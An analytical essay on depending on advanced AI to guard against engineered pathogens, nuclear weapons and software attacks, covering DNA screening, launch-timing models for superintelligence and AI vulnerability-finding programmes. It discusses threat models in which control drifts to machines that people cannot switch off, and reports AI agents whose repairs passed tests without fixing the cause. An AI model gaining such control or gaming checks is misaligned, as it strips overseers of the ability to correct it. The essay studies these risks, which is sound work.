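# Relying on Advanced AI to Manage Other Dangerous Technologies, and the Problem of Unrecognised Dependence

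## Two claims about AI and dangerous technologies

Engineered pathogens, cyber attack tools and nuclear weapons add to catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Writers on technology have disagreed since at least 2000 about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects that risk. Some expect capable AI to help people control the other dangers, for example by detecting a new pathogen early or finding flaws in software before attackers do. Others answer that people cannot safely depend on something without recognising that they depend on it.

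Both sides can cite the screening of DNA orders as evidence. Researchers can order a particular stretch of DNA from companies that make it to specification. The same service could supply parts of a dangerous virus, so many companies check orders before filling them. In the United States, this practice goes back to voluntary federal guidance issued in 2010. Edward You represented the FBI in that work. In his essay *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls that the drafters had to find out what people were ordering and with what intent, but did much less about intent.

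In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes from inside the industry how companies screen DNA orders. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack adds that AI makes this method less reliable, because someone with AI tools may be able to alter a sequence while keeping its dangerous function, and the altered version may not resemble anything in the databases.

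Suppose a laboratory responds to this problem by using its own AI to screen orders. The system reads each order, predicts what the molecule would do, checks the customer and returns a verdict within minutes. It catches redesigned sequences that the old database missed. Over five years, the biologists who used to investigate suspicious orders retire or move to other work, and the database licence lapses. The laboratory now stops more dangerous orders than it ever did, but nobody there could screen an order without the AI.

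In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make nucleic acid synthesis screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes a wider American move from voluntary practice towards executive and legislative action.

### Kurzweil's chain of protections

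The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006) presented the hopeful claim as a series of defences, each of which has to be more intelligent than the threat it counters. Tiny machines made by nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, could protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent technology could protect them from destructive nanotechnology. He then asked what would protect people from a hostile intelligence greater than their own. His rule does not solve this problem, because it calls for a defence that is more intelligent still, which would pose the same problem.

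So he turned to values. He reasoned that AI will grow out of human civilisation and may embody openness, free exchange of information and democracy if that civilisation does. He conceded that this is not foolproof but called it the best that people can do.

People who built their defences as Kurzweil describes would depend on AI, the one technology he concedes he could not secure, for protection from every other danger. If the AI failed or turned on them, they would lose their check on nanotechnology, and with it their confidence in the machines guarding them against viruses.

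Kurzweil also thought that the work of defence would never be finished. He wrote that no particular defence will last indefinitely, because the attacking technology keeps getting more sophisticated. People also have to build the defence before the attack. In the worst case he imagined, self-copying machines spread unnoticed through the living world and then multiply everywhere at once, destroying it in about 90 minutes, by which point it would be too late to start designing a defence. The scenario is speculation, and Kurzweil gave no calculation for the 90 minutes. Still, the reasoning applies to less exotic dangers, and it brings his argument closer to his opponents' worry, because people cannot easily give up a defence that they must have ready in advance and keep improving.

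### Joy's essay and the drift into dependence

By 2006 Kurzweil had been arguing for years with Bill Joy, a software engineer who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) reprinted a passage that had troubled him since he read it in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

The passage assumes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. It predicts that control would shift to the machines gradually, without people handing over power on purpose or machines seizing it. As society's problems grow more complex and the machines grow more intelligent, people leave more decisions to them because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for any human to make. The machines are then in effective control, and people cannot turn them off, because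 doing so "would amount to suicide".

Kurzweil does not reveal until the next page that this author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. His sixteen bomb attacks killed three people and injured 23, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The passage comes from his manifesto, which The Washington Post (1995) printed under duress in the hope of ending the attacks. One bomb gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called the crimes murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. He also wrote that he "saw some merit in the reasoning" of this one passage, and that calling Kaczynski a Luddite was not enough to dismiss the argument.

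I̶t has a gap, though.

The passage does not show that people who delegate a decision must also lose the ability to make it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organisation can keep legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to it, and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper argues that this is not inevitable, because independent backup systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over all make the system easier to interrupt. The people Kaczynski describes may also know that they cannot switch the machines off. His argument therefore supports a fear of dependence in general better than it supports the narrower claim about unrecognised dependence.

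Joy also rejected the kind of remedy Kurzweil favoured, because he thought that defensive shields against genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would come too late and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research instead. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed an artificial immune system for the living world, and Joy objected that it might attack the living world. Kurzweil answered that the human immune system sometimes attacks the body too, but that nobody would survive long without one.

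In an earlier reply, *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil used computer viruses as a precedent. They had once seemed able to destroy the networks they infected, but defences had developed in response. He estimated the remaining damage at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks, but did not show how he reached that figure. He granted that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but thought this strengthened his case because people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat.

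However, more effort does not guarantee success. Defenders can tolerate a steady trickle of computer viruses only because each does limited harm. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* contrasts this with biology, where a screening system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap.

### What it means to depend on an AI safeguard

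An AI safeguard is a measure that protects against a dangerous technology and needs an AI system to work. The hypothetical laboratory's new screening system is an AI safeguard, unlike its old routine of a database search followed by a biologist's enquiries.

A function depends on something if the function would fail without it and no substitute could be ready in time. If the laboratory lost its AI on Monday and had trained screeners at work on Tuesday, it would not have depended on the AI, because its orders could wait a day. The time available to arrange a substitute varies with the job. A laboratory can hold its orders for a week, but an attacker may strike a computer network before its defenders have a substitute ready.

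Without its AI, the laboratory can still keep dangerous DNA out of the post by shipping nothing, but it cannot supply researchers safely. Closing is a real protection, but customers with stalled experiments will press the laboratory to reopen, and its own accountants probably will too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the same problem in finance, medicine and logistics, where people have the technical ability to stop a system but face strong practical pressure to keep it running.

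A fallback is another way to perform a function when the usual one fails. Many organisations have a documented fallback. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) counts human takeover as a control only if the organisation staffs it, keeps people competent to work without the AI, and exercises it often enough to keep it usable. The paper calls a fallback that no longer works "fictional". The laboratory's binder of manual procedures would fail all three conditions, since it relies on a database that the laboratory no longer licenses and biologists who have left.

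A contract with a second AI supplier might work better, provided the second system does not share the first one's weakness. After a series of computer outages in November 2026, experts cited in Daily Sabah's *Too connected?* warned that backups and alternative suppliers may have the same underlying vulnerabilities.

A dependence is unrecognised if the people responsible for the function do not know of it or have made no provision for it. This covers both a director who trusts the binder and one who knows it is useless but has never found the money to replace it. The term fits the second director a little awkwardly, but both are in the same position when the AI stops. The technicians may have known all along that they could not screen by hand, but that helps only if someone with the authority to act on it finds out.

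All of this can happen without anyone overestimating the AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates overreliance, which is trust in an AI system beyond its actual capabilities, from the loss of skill that follows as AI takes over the work. The laboratory might not be overrelying on its system, which screens better than the old staff did, but each sensible decision to use it still makes working without it slightly harder.

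### Three questions that people run together

Someone who calls an AI safeguard "reliable" may mean that AI can provide the protection, that it will keep providing it, or that people would notice how much they depend on it. Evidence for one of these claims only weakly supports the others.

Whether AI can do the work is the easiest question to test. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening tools on fragments of AI-redesigned proteins of concern, and two robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) could lower total risk also depends on AI being able to do the work. But testing a tool today does not establish whether it will be available next year.

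Even a capable AI system can become unavailable if equipment fails, a supplier closes, or a government intervenes. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described Mythos as a cybersecurity model available only to partners in the Project Glasswing programme.

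No machine had broken down. The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available and the government later lifted the ban on Fable, as ChinaTalk notes. Fable 5 had also been on the market for only three days, so people had had little time to forget how to work without it. Losing access would have done much more harm to the hypothetical laboratory, after five years of use.

Whether people would notice their need is harder to measure, because they have little occasion to discover it while a safeguard is working. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that overreliance "evolves silently" and becomes extremely difficult to reverse, though this is one person's opinion, not a survey result. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* quotes the journalist John Herrman, who wrote after the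 November outages of "systems that most people don't understand or even know exist". Public ignorance of this sort does little harm if the engineers in charge know what they depend on and have prepared for its loss. The laboratory's director needs to know what would happen without its AI, even if its customers have never heard of it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the answers combine. Suppose the laboratory's old staff missed 1 dangerous order in 100 and the AI misses 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the AI is out of service one day in 100 and that dangerous orders arrive evenly through the year.

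| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Dangerous orders that get through |
|---|---|
| Staff screen by hand all year | 1.00% |
| AI screens; the laboratory holds orders during outages | 0.10% |
| AI screens; practised staff take over during outages | 0.11% |
| AI screens; orders go out unchecked during outages | 1.10% |

The last row describes the laboratory whose managers believe that somebody is following the binder. Its AI is ten times better than the old staff, yet the public is slightly less safe than before. That figure assumes that attackers place orders at random times, so it understates the risk if an attacker learns when the AI is down and orders that day.

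## The argument that advanced AI lowers total risk

A government that postpones superintelligence still has to worry about nuclear war, and about laboratories that get better at altering viruses every year. Waiting for safer AI therefore costs some safety too. The argument that advanced AI lowers total risk starts from that cost and has four steps:

1. Technologies other than AI create a background risk, a yearly chance of catastrophe that may be small in any one year but accumulates over decades.
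2. The arrival of superintelligence brings a transition risk, a one-off chance that introducing it causes a catastrophe.
3. If the transition goes well, people can use superintelligence to remove most of the background risk.
4. Delay is therefore worthwhile only while it lowers the transition risk by enough to make up for the background risk that people run in the meantime.

Someone can accept every step and still want to wait for decades, because the steps leave the size of each risk open.

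### Which technology should arrive first

The argument began as a claim about the order in which technologies are invented. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked the ways humanity might come to a sudden end. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, because someone might release self-copying machines like those in Kurzweil's worst case. Nuclear war came second, and badly programmed superintelligence ranked above an engineered virus. He offered the ranking tentatively, as a basis for discussion.

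He also thought that such a destructive machine would be much easier to build than a defence against it, which would leave everyone vulnerable for a time. In a small example from biology, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had already accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom argued that it would be safer to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology. He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks in either order. If they face those risks first and survive, superintelligence can help them manage nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive it without that help and then face the risks of superintelligence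 anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 10% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of surviving both. If superintelligence comes first and completely removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance rises to 90%. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous in either order. Suppose instead that nanotechnology carries only a 5% risk, and that researchers use the extra years to cut the risk from superintelligence to 2%. Then humanity has a 93% chance of surviving both if nanotechnology comes first, compared with 90% if superintelligence does.

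In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2008) asked whether AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, and whether nanotechnology would help them deal with AI. He thought AI with safe goals, which he called Friendly AI, would help with nearly any other problem. Nanotechnology might supply enormous computers, which would make AI easier to build but would not make it easier to give that AI safe goals. All else being equal, he wanted Friendly AI to be developed before nanotechnology.

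Yudkowsky also had a practical objection to Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research. He argued that one well-funded group can speed up a technology, but slowing one down takes a large political movement, and stopping one tends to require agreement from everyone, which he considered impossible. He therefore advised people to think about which technologies they could realistically speed up or slow down.

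Bostrom and Yudkowsky have also both favoured waiting. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the background risk low compared with the risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, this was a large part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. This is compatible with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, because he was praising AI that turns out well, and he now thinks that AI built soon almost certainly would not turn out well.

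### A model of when to launch

Binder (2021), whose work Bostrom summarises, turned this trade-off into a small mathematical model. Suppose one decision-maker can launch superintelligence at any time, t years from now. Until then the world runs a constant background risk of b a year, so its chance of reaching the launch date is e^(-bt). The launch itself causes a catastrophe with probability r(t). Safety research lowers that probability at a steady proportional rate g, so r(t) = r0 × e^(-gt), where r0 is the risk of launching today. After a successful launch, nothing else can go wrong. The overall chance of survival is then:

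S(t) = e^(-bt) × (1 − r(t))

Waiting slightly longer has two effects. It costs b × (1 − r) a year, because a catastrophe in the meantime makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. It gains g × r a year, because that is how fast the transition risk is falling. (The gain minus the cost, multiplied by e^(-bt), is the slope of S.) Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and the best moment to launch comes when they match:

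g × r = b × (1 − r), which gives r = b/(b + g)

The starting risk r0 does not affect this threshold, only how long researchers take to reach it, which is t = (1/g) × ln(r0 × (b + g)/b). If the risk is already below the threshold, launching immediately is best.

In an example with invented numbers, the transition risk starts at 10% and falls at a rate of 10% a year. If the background risk is 1% a year, the threshold is 0.01/0.11, or 9.1%, and the best launch date is about 1 year away. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, the threshold drops to 2.0% and the best launch date is about 16 years away.

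| Launch date (invented numbers) | Chance of survival, background risk 1% a year | Chance of survival, background risk 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| After 1 year | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| After 16 years | 83.5% | 94.9% |
| After 50 years | 60.6% | 90.4% |

When the background risk is 1%, waiting the recommended year raises the chance of survival only from 90.00% to about 90.05%. A wrong estimate of the background risk matters much more. Someone who estimates it at 0.2% and waits 16 years loses about 6.5 percentage points of survival probability if the true figure is 1%. Assuming 1% and launching after a year loses about 4 points if the true figure is 0.2%.

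In Binder's model, a very pessimistic starting estimate of AI risk lengthens the wait. If the transition risk begins at 99% and the other numbers stay the same, the best launch date is 24 years away with the higher background risk and 39 years away with the lower one. Someone as worried as Yudkowsky could therefore use the same model and conclude that the world should wait a generation before launching advanced AI.

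### How large is the background risk?

Nobody has a good way to measure b, and the closest thing to expert testimony is often a guess. For example, Bostrom repeats a report that President Kennedy put the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. That was one man's estimate, and a nuclear war would not necessarily kill a large share of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

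Kenzi Amodei, whose views appear in *Superintelligence 27*, used astronomy to argue that Bostrom's 2014 book had underestimated the background risk. People can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of another civilisation among them. Some step between the birth of a star and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must therefore be extraordinarily hard. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilisations at about this stage. The cause is probably one of the other dangers rather than a rogue superintelligence, which would presumably spread through space itself and be visible to astronomers.

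This is ingenious but weak evidence. The hard step may lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, in which case the empty sky is not evidence about the coming century. Readers of the guide also pointed out that an AI could wipe out its makers and then stay on their planet. Another reader doubted that the known dangers, even combined, are deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation.

The background risk need not stay constant either, but in the model only superintelligence can lower it. This leads to the strange result that if safety research makes no progress, g is zero, the threshold becomes 100%, and the decision-maker should launch at once even with a transition risk of 99%. Under this reasoning, a constant yearly risk eventually kills everyone, so a 1% chance of permanent safety is better than none, and centuries of ordinary life before the end have no value.

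People have other ways to lower the background risk, such as arms control and better vaccines, which would make it less dangerous to wait for safer AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends reducing every source of risk by influencing which technologies develop first. This is close to defensive acceleration, the policy of speeding up technologies that protect more than they endanger. In the invented example, if governments halved the background risk from 1% to 0.5%, the best waiting time would rise from 1 year to about 7.

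AI companies can also raise the background risk, b, if their early systems help people make weapons. Under the same formula, that increase strengthens the case for finishing superintelligence sooner. If such systems raised b from 0.2% to 1%, the recommended wait would fall from 16 years to 1, and the best achievable chance of survival would fall from 95% to 90%.

### Who chooses the launch date?

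Binder's model has a single decision-maker who wants humanity to survive. Governments and companies also care about their own survival, so they may act on a higher b than humanity faces. In the invented example, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a transition risk of 9.1%. If the risk to humanity is 0.2% a year, everyone else would want that government to wait until the transition risk fell to 2.0%.

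Competition makes this worse because it may leave no one able to choose the launch date that Binder's model recommends, even if that date is the best one for humanity. Tan's *The Suicide Region* argues that standard investment theory predicts that actors facing extreme uncertainty will delay, yet the United States and China are accelerating their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a preemption game, in which each side fears that the other will move first.

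### Counting the lives of people now alive

Critics had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but in 2026 Bostrom compared it to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease runs a small risk of dying every day, and the risk builds up. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but it could also add many years of life. Bostrom argued that everyone alive is in this position, because about 170,000 people die each day and ageing will eventually kill the rest.

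His simplest model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when:

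(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x below about 97%

Almost all of this result comes from curing ageing. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk under the same calculation would be one in three. Engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons barely affect the result. The 97% figure is therefore poor evidence that AI would lower catastrophic risk, since it would be about the same in a world with no dangerous technologies.

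When Bostrom allows the launch date to vary, he gets a rule of the same form as Binder's. In place of the background risk he uses the ordinary death rate, which is 1/40 or 2.5% a year. Launching becomes best once the transition risk falls to:

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + g)

Here m0 is the death rate before launch and m1 is the much lower rate afterwards, 1/1,400 a year. If g is again 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. Someone who starts with a transition risk of 10% is below the threshold and should launch at once. With the same safety research and a background risk of 0.2%, someone concerned only with humanity's survival would wait 16 years. Better estimates of the dangers would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what to count.

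#### Refinements to the simple model

Several of Bostrom's additions make waiting more attractive. One is a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes distant centuries of life count for less. Another is people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Other additions make waiting less attractive. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, people lose more by waiting, although making it a thousand times as good changes little further. He also argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours speed, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

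Bostrom refines the argument by separating the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across intellectual work) is ready from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the system itself to study. They might make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, then slow down as the easier problems run out. On this view, a month of delay once the system exists would improve safety more than a month of delay now. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is better to reach AGI faster so that this research can start sooner.

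This depends heavily on the burst of progress, which he assumes and does not measure. If the hardest safety problems only become visible years into the work, a short pause would end before researchers reached them.

He also lets the death rate change around the time AGI becomes possible. Nearly complete systems might spread the ability to make biological weapons or help start a major war, which would favour a shorter pause, while a medical breakthrough would favour a longer one. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and face less mortality than in 10 years at today's rates. *Superintelligence 27* had made the related point that once people have even a modest chance of much longer lives, those who care only about the living should become afraid of catastrophe again.

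Finally, Bostrom replaces a fixed launch date with a rule that depends on test results. At first, the decision-maker gives equal weight to seven possible levels of risk between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a further 20%, and a system with risk r fails each test with probability r. Repeated failures delay the launch, while repeated passes bring it forward. These tests can expose a very dangerous system but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Bostrom adds that they help only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision in response to the results.

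#### The limits Bostrom sets on his result

Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He treats the launch as a single event, though he expects the real process to be more gradual. He also says nobody fully controls the timing, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Much of the paper's final part is about how a pause could go wrong. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, drive research into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Developers might also keep improving hardware and algorithms during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. The paper favours having the leading developer use its head start to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. It notes that such a lead is currently only a few months.

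Still, he offers the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this position abhorrent in present circumstances. He was surprised that Bostrom left out future people, since Bostrom's earlier work had stressed how enormous their number might be. He describes Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown the conclusions when someone objects. Häggström argues that researchers are responsible for which question they answer first, particularly if a catastrophe might prevent them from answering the other.

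That criticism is partly fair. Bostrom states the paper's limits plainly, but a paper that ends with a slogan about what to do will influence people who skip those limits. But Häggström makes the paper sound more reckless than it is when he says that it sometimes recommends launching immediately with a 95% risk of doom. In Bostrom's basic timing model, launching immediately at that risk is best only if safety research lowers the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, so that waiting would achieve almost nothing.

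Häggström also objects that Bostrom replaces what people really want with a narrow interest in their own well-being. He suggests, without citing a survey, that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some aversion to risk, and for people who care about their relatives, but he concludes that concern for the young and concern for the old roughly cancel out. His calculation does not account for a woman who would give up centuries of life so that her unborn great-grandchildren could exist.

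Consent is a harder problem for Bostrom. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and proposes that developers obtain the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss this. Replacing his model with Binder's would not help, because a majority might refuse a gamble that improves humanity's odds, and nobody would have the authority to overrule them on the basis of a mathematical result.

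### Would a successful launch end the danger?

All of these models depend on superintelligence removing most of the background risk. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect this. A system with the right goals could advise leaders on the consequences of their decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks superintelligence could also increase the risk. He worries about "recipes for ruin", his term for instructions that would lead to catastrophic damage if followed, and that are simple and cheap enough for a small group with ordinary education and resources to carry out. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects people to discover such recipes eventually if research continues under existing institutions, and he expects superintelligence to make this happen much sooner.

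Nielsen presents this as an opinion and admits that he has not argued for it in detail. Doing so is difficult partly because any path to catastrophe that a person can already describe in full did not take superhuman intelligence to find. He offers the historical example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen does not think Leahy was foolish, because the idea that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city when brought together sounds absurd without a good deal of modern physics. More knowledge could reveal other possibilities that sound equally absurd now.

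One reply is that experiments take time, so even a very intelligent system could not make rapid scientific progress by thought alone. Nielsen grants that some of these delays would remain, but he expects superintelligence to remove many of the current ones.

A better reply for Bostrom's side comes from Nielsen himself. Whether a discovery is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what people have already built. A virus that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous to a country that already has an effective shield. A superintelligence might therefore prepare defences against a dangerous discovery before anyone makes it.

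This would not work against every threat. Nielsen thinks there may be "dominant" recipes, which people could hardly defend against, whatever else they had invented. The only protection would be to suppress the research that leads to them. Unlike curing a disease, this would require someone to monitor laboratories everywhere indefinitely.

Even an extraordinarily powerful system that did exactly what it was told could do great harm if it served Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. Nielsen thinks the most important factor is how much power the system confers, whether on its user or on itself. Making an AI reliably obedient therefore lowers only part of the transition risk. The rest depends on who gives the instructions, and that could change under a new owner or government years after a successful launch.

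### The assumption that protection lasts

Binder's formula has no term for danger after launch, which amounts to assuming that protection, once gained, lasts. Bostrom's 2026 model includes a low death rate after launch, but that rate stays constant for centuries.

Some economists treat the danger from AI as spread over time instead of coming all at once. As Bostrom summarises it, Jones (2024) models an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same extinction risk in every year it runs, so the question is how long to keep it running. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended this work to include pauses for safety research, and in August 2025 reported an error in the code. The program had returned solutions that were better only than similar ones. In the corrected version, pauses were worthwhile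 under some settings, which shows that even a published model of this kind can be wrong about whether to wait.

The assumption is more reasonable for some kinds of protection than for others. If an AI helps governments negotiate the dismantling of their nuclear arsenals, the warheads remain dismantled after somebody switches the AI off, although people still know how to build new ones. If the AI instead intercepts attacks every day, the protection ends when the AI stops. Kurzweil's belief that no particular defence lasts indefinitely suggests that much of the protection would be of this second kind. There would then be a yearly chance of catastrophe even with AI safeguards, and Binder's formula does not include this residual risk.

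That residual risk could also be worse than the old background risk in one respect, because other people may keep improving the weapons while the AI holds off attacks. If the AI failed after fifty years, its users would face weapons developed over that time that they had never had to stop themselves.

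## AI as a defence against attacks on software

A software repair remains in place after the AI that helped produce it is switched off. The largest recent programmes for defending software with AI mainly produce repairs, so their protection should last. But AI now finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, and attackers can also use AI to find flaws.

### From a flaw to an installed repair

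A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, and a patch is a repair for it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a library of encryption code that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers. Ending a danger like this takes six steps:

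1. **Find the flaw.** The older automatic method is fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one crashes it. AI models can also read the code and work out where it might fail. AI has sped up this step the most.
2. **Confirm it.** Someone reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. AI can help, but Anthropic mostly relies on staff at outside security firms.
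3. **Write a repair.** AI can draft one in minutes.
4. **Test it.** Computers can check that the program still runs and that the known attack fails. People still have to catch repairs that pass these tests but are wrong.
5. **Distribute it.** The program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, accept the repair and publish a new version. Companies that built the old version into their own products have to update those too.
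6. **Install it.** The owner of each device has to run the update, unless the device updates itself.

The later steps are slow partly because few people are available to do them. Much of the world's software relies on open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers often maintain it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs.

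### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition to see how many of these steps machines could perform. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for using language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. A system could earn up to two points for proving that a flaw existed and up to six for repairing it, with fewer for late answers.

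According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, or 68% of all those planted. They submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11 of them. All 11 were in Java programs, as DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows, and the teams repaired none of the six real flaws they found in C programs. The organisers counted the results and had an answer key for the planted flaws, but they did not measure whether anyone installed the repairs.

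Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25 real flaws in the competition's records, of which the teams had repaired 12. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but their findings are not especially favourable to the systems. An ordinary fuzzer could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and the winner gained much of its lead by staying in operation. The researchers concluded that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

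They also asked two simpler AI agents to repair the planted flaws, giving them an input that triggered each one. One agent's repairs passed every automatic test for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected its repairs for 20 of those. The other agent's repairs passed the tests for 57, and the reviewers rejected 26. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others introduced new bugs. Running both agents cost about $340, and checking their work by hand took two person-weeks.

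Both agents used a model from February 2025, so agents using newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The best finalists already did better, with about four in five of the winner's repairs judged correct. But a maintainer who accepted every repair that passed the tests would still accept some bad ones, and would need a person to find them.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public because it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 partners took part at first. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

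In the first weeks, the partners found more than ten thousand flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic did not publish the total number repaired, but it reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model. Firefox normally updates itself, so those repairs probably reached many users quickly.

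More detailed figures exist for the open-source programs that Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded its early figures in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws in open-source programs | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
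| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Repairs installed by users | not counted | not counted |

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% as real. That share includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers may never fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without the outside check.

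Maintainers repaired about 3.2 flaws a day between the two dates. At that rate, they would need almost four years to repair the remaining reported flaws, even if Anthropic found no more. This estimate is rough because some reports are mistaken and maintainers may fix flaws without announcing it. In May, Anthropic also said that few flaws had been repaired because the usual 90 days before it publishes a flaw had barely begun. By November, that period would ordinarily have ended for any flaw reported before August.

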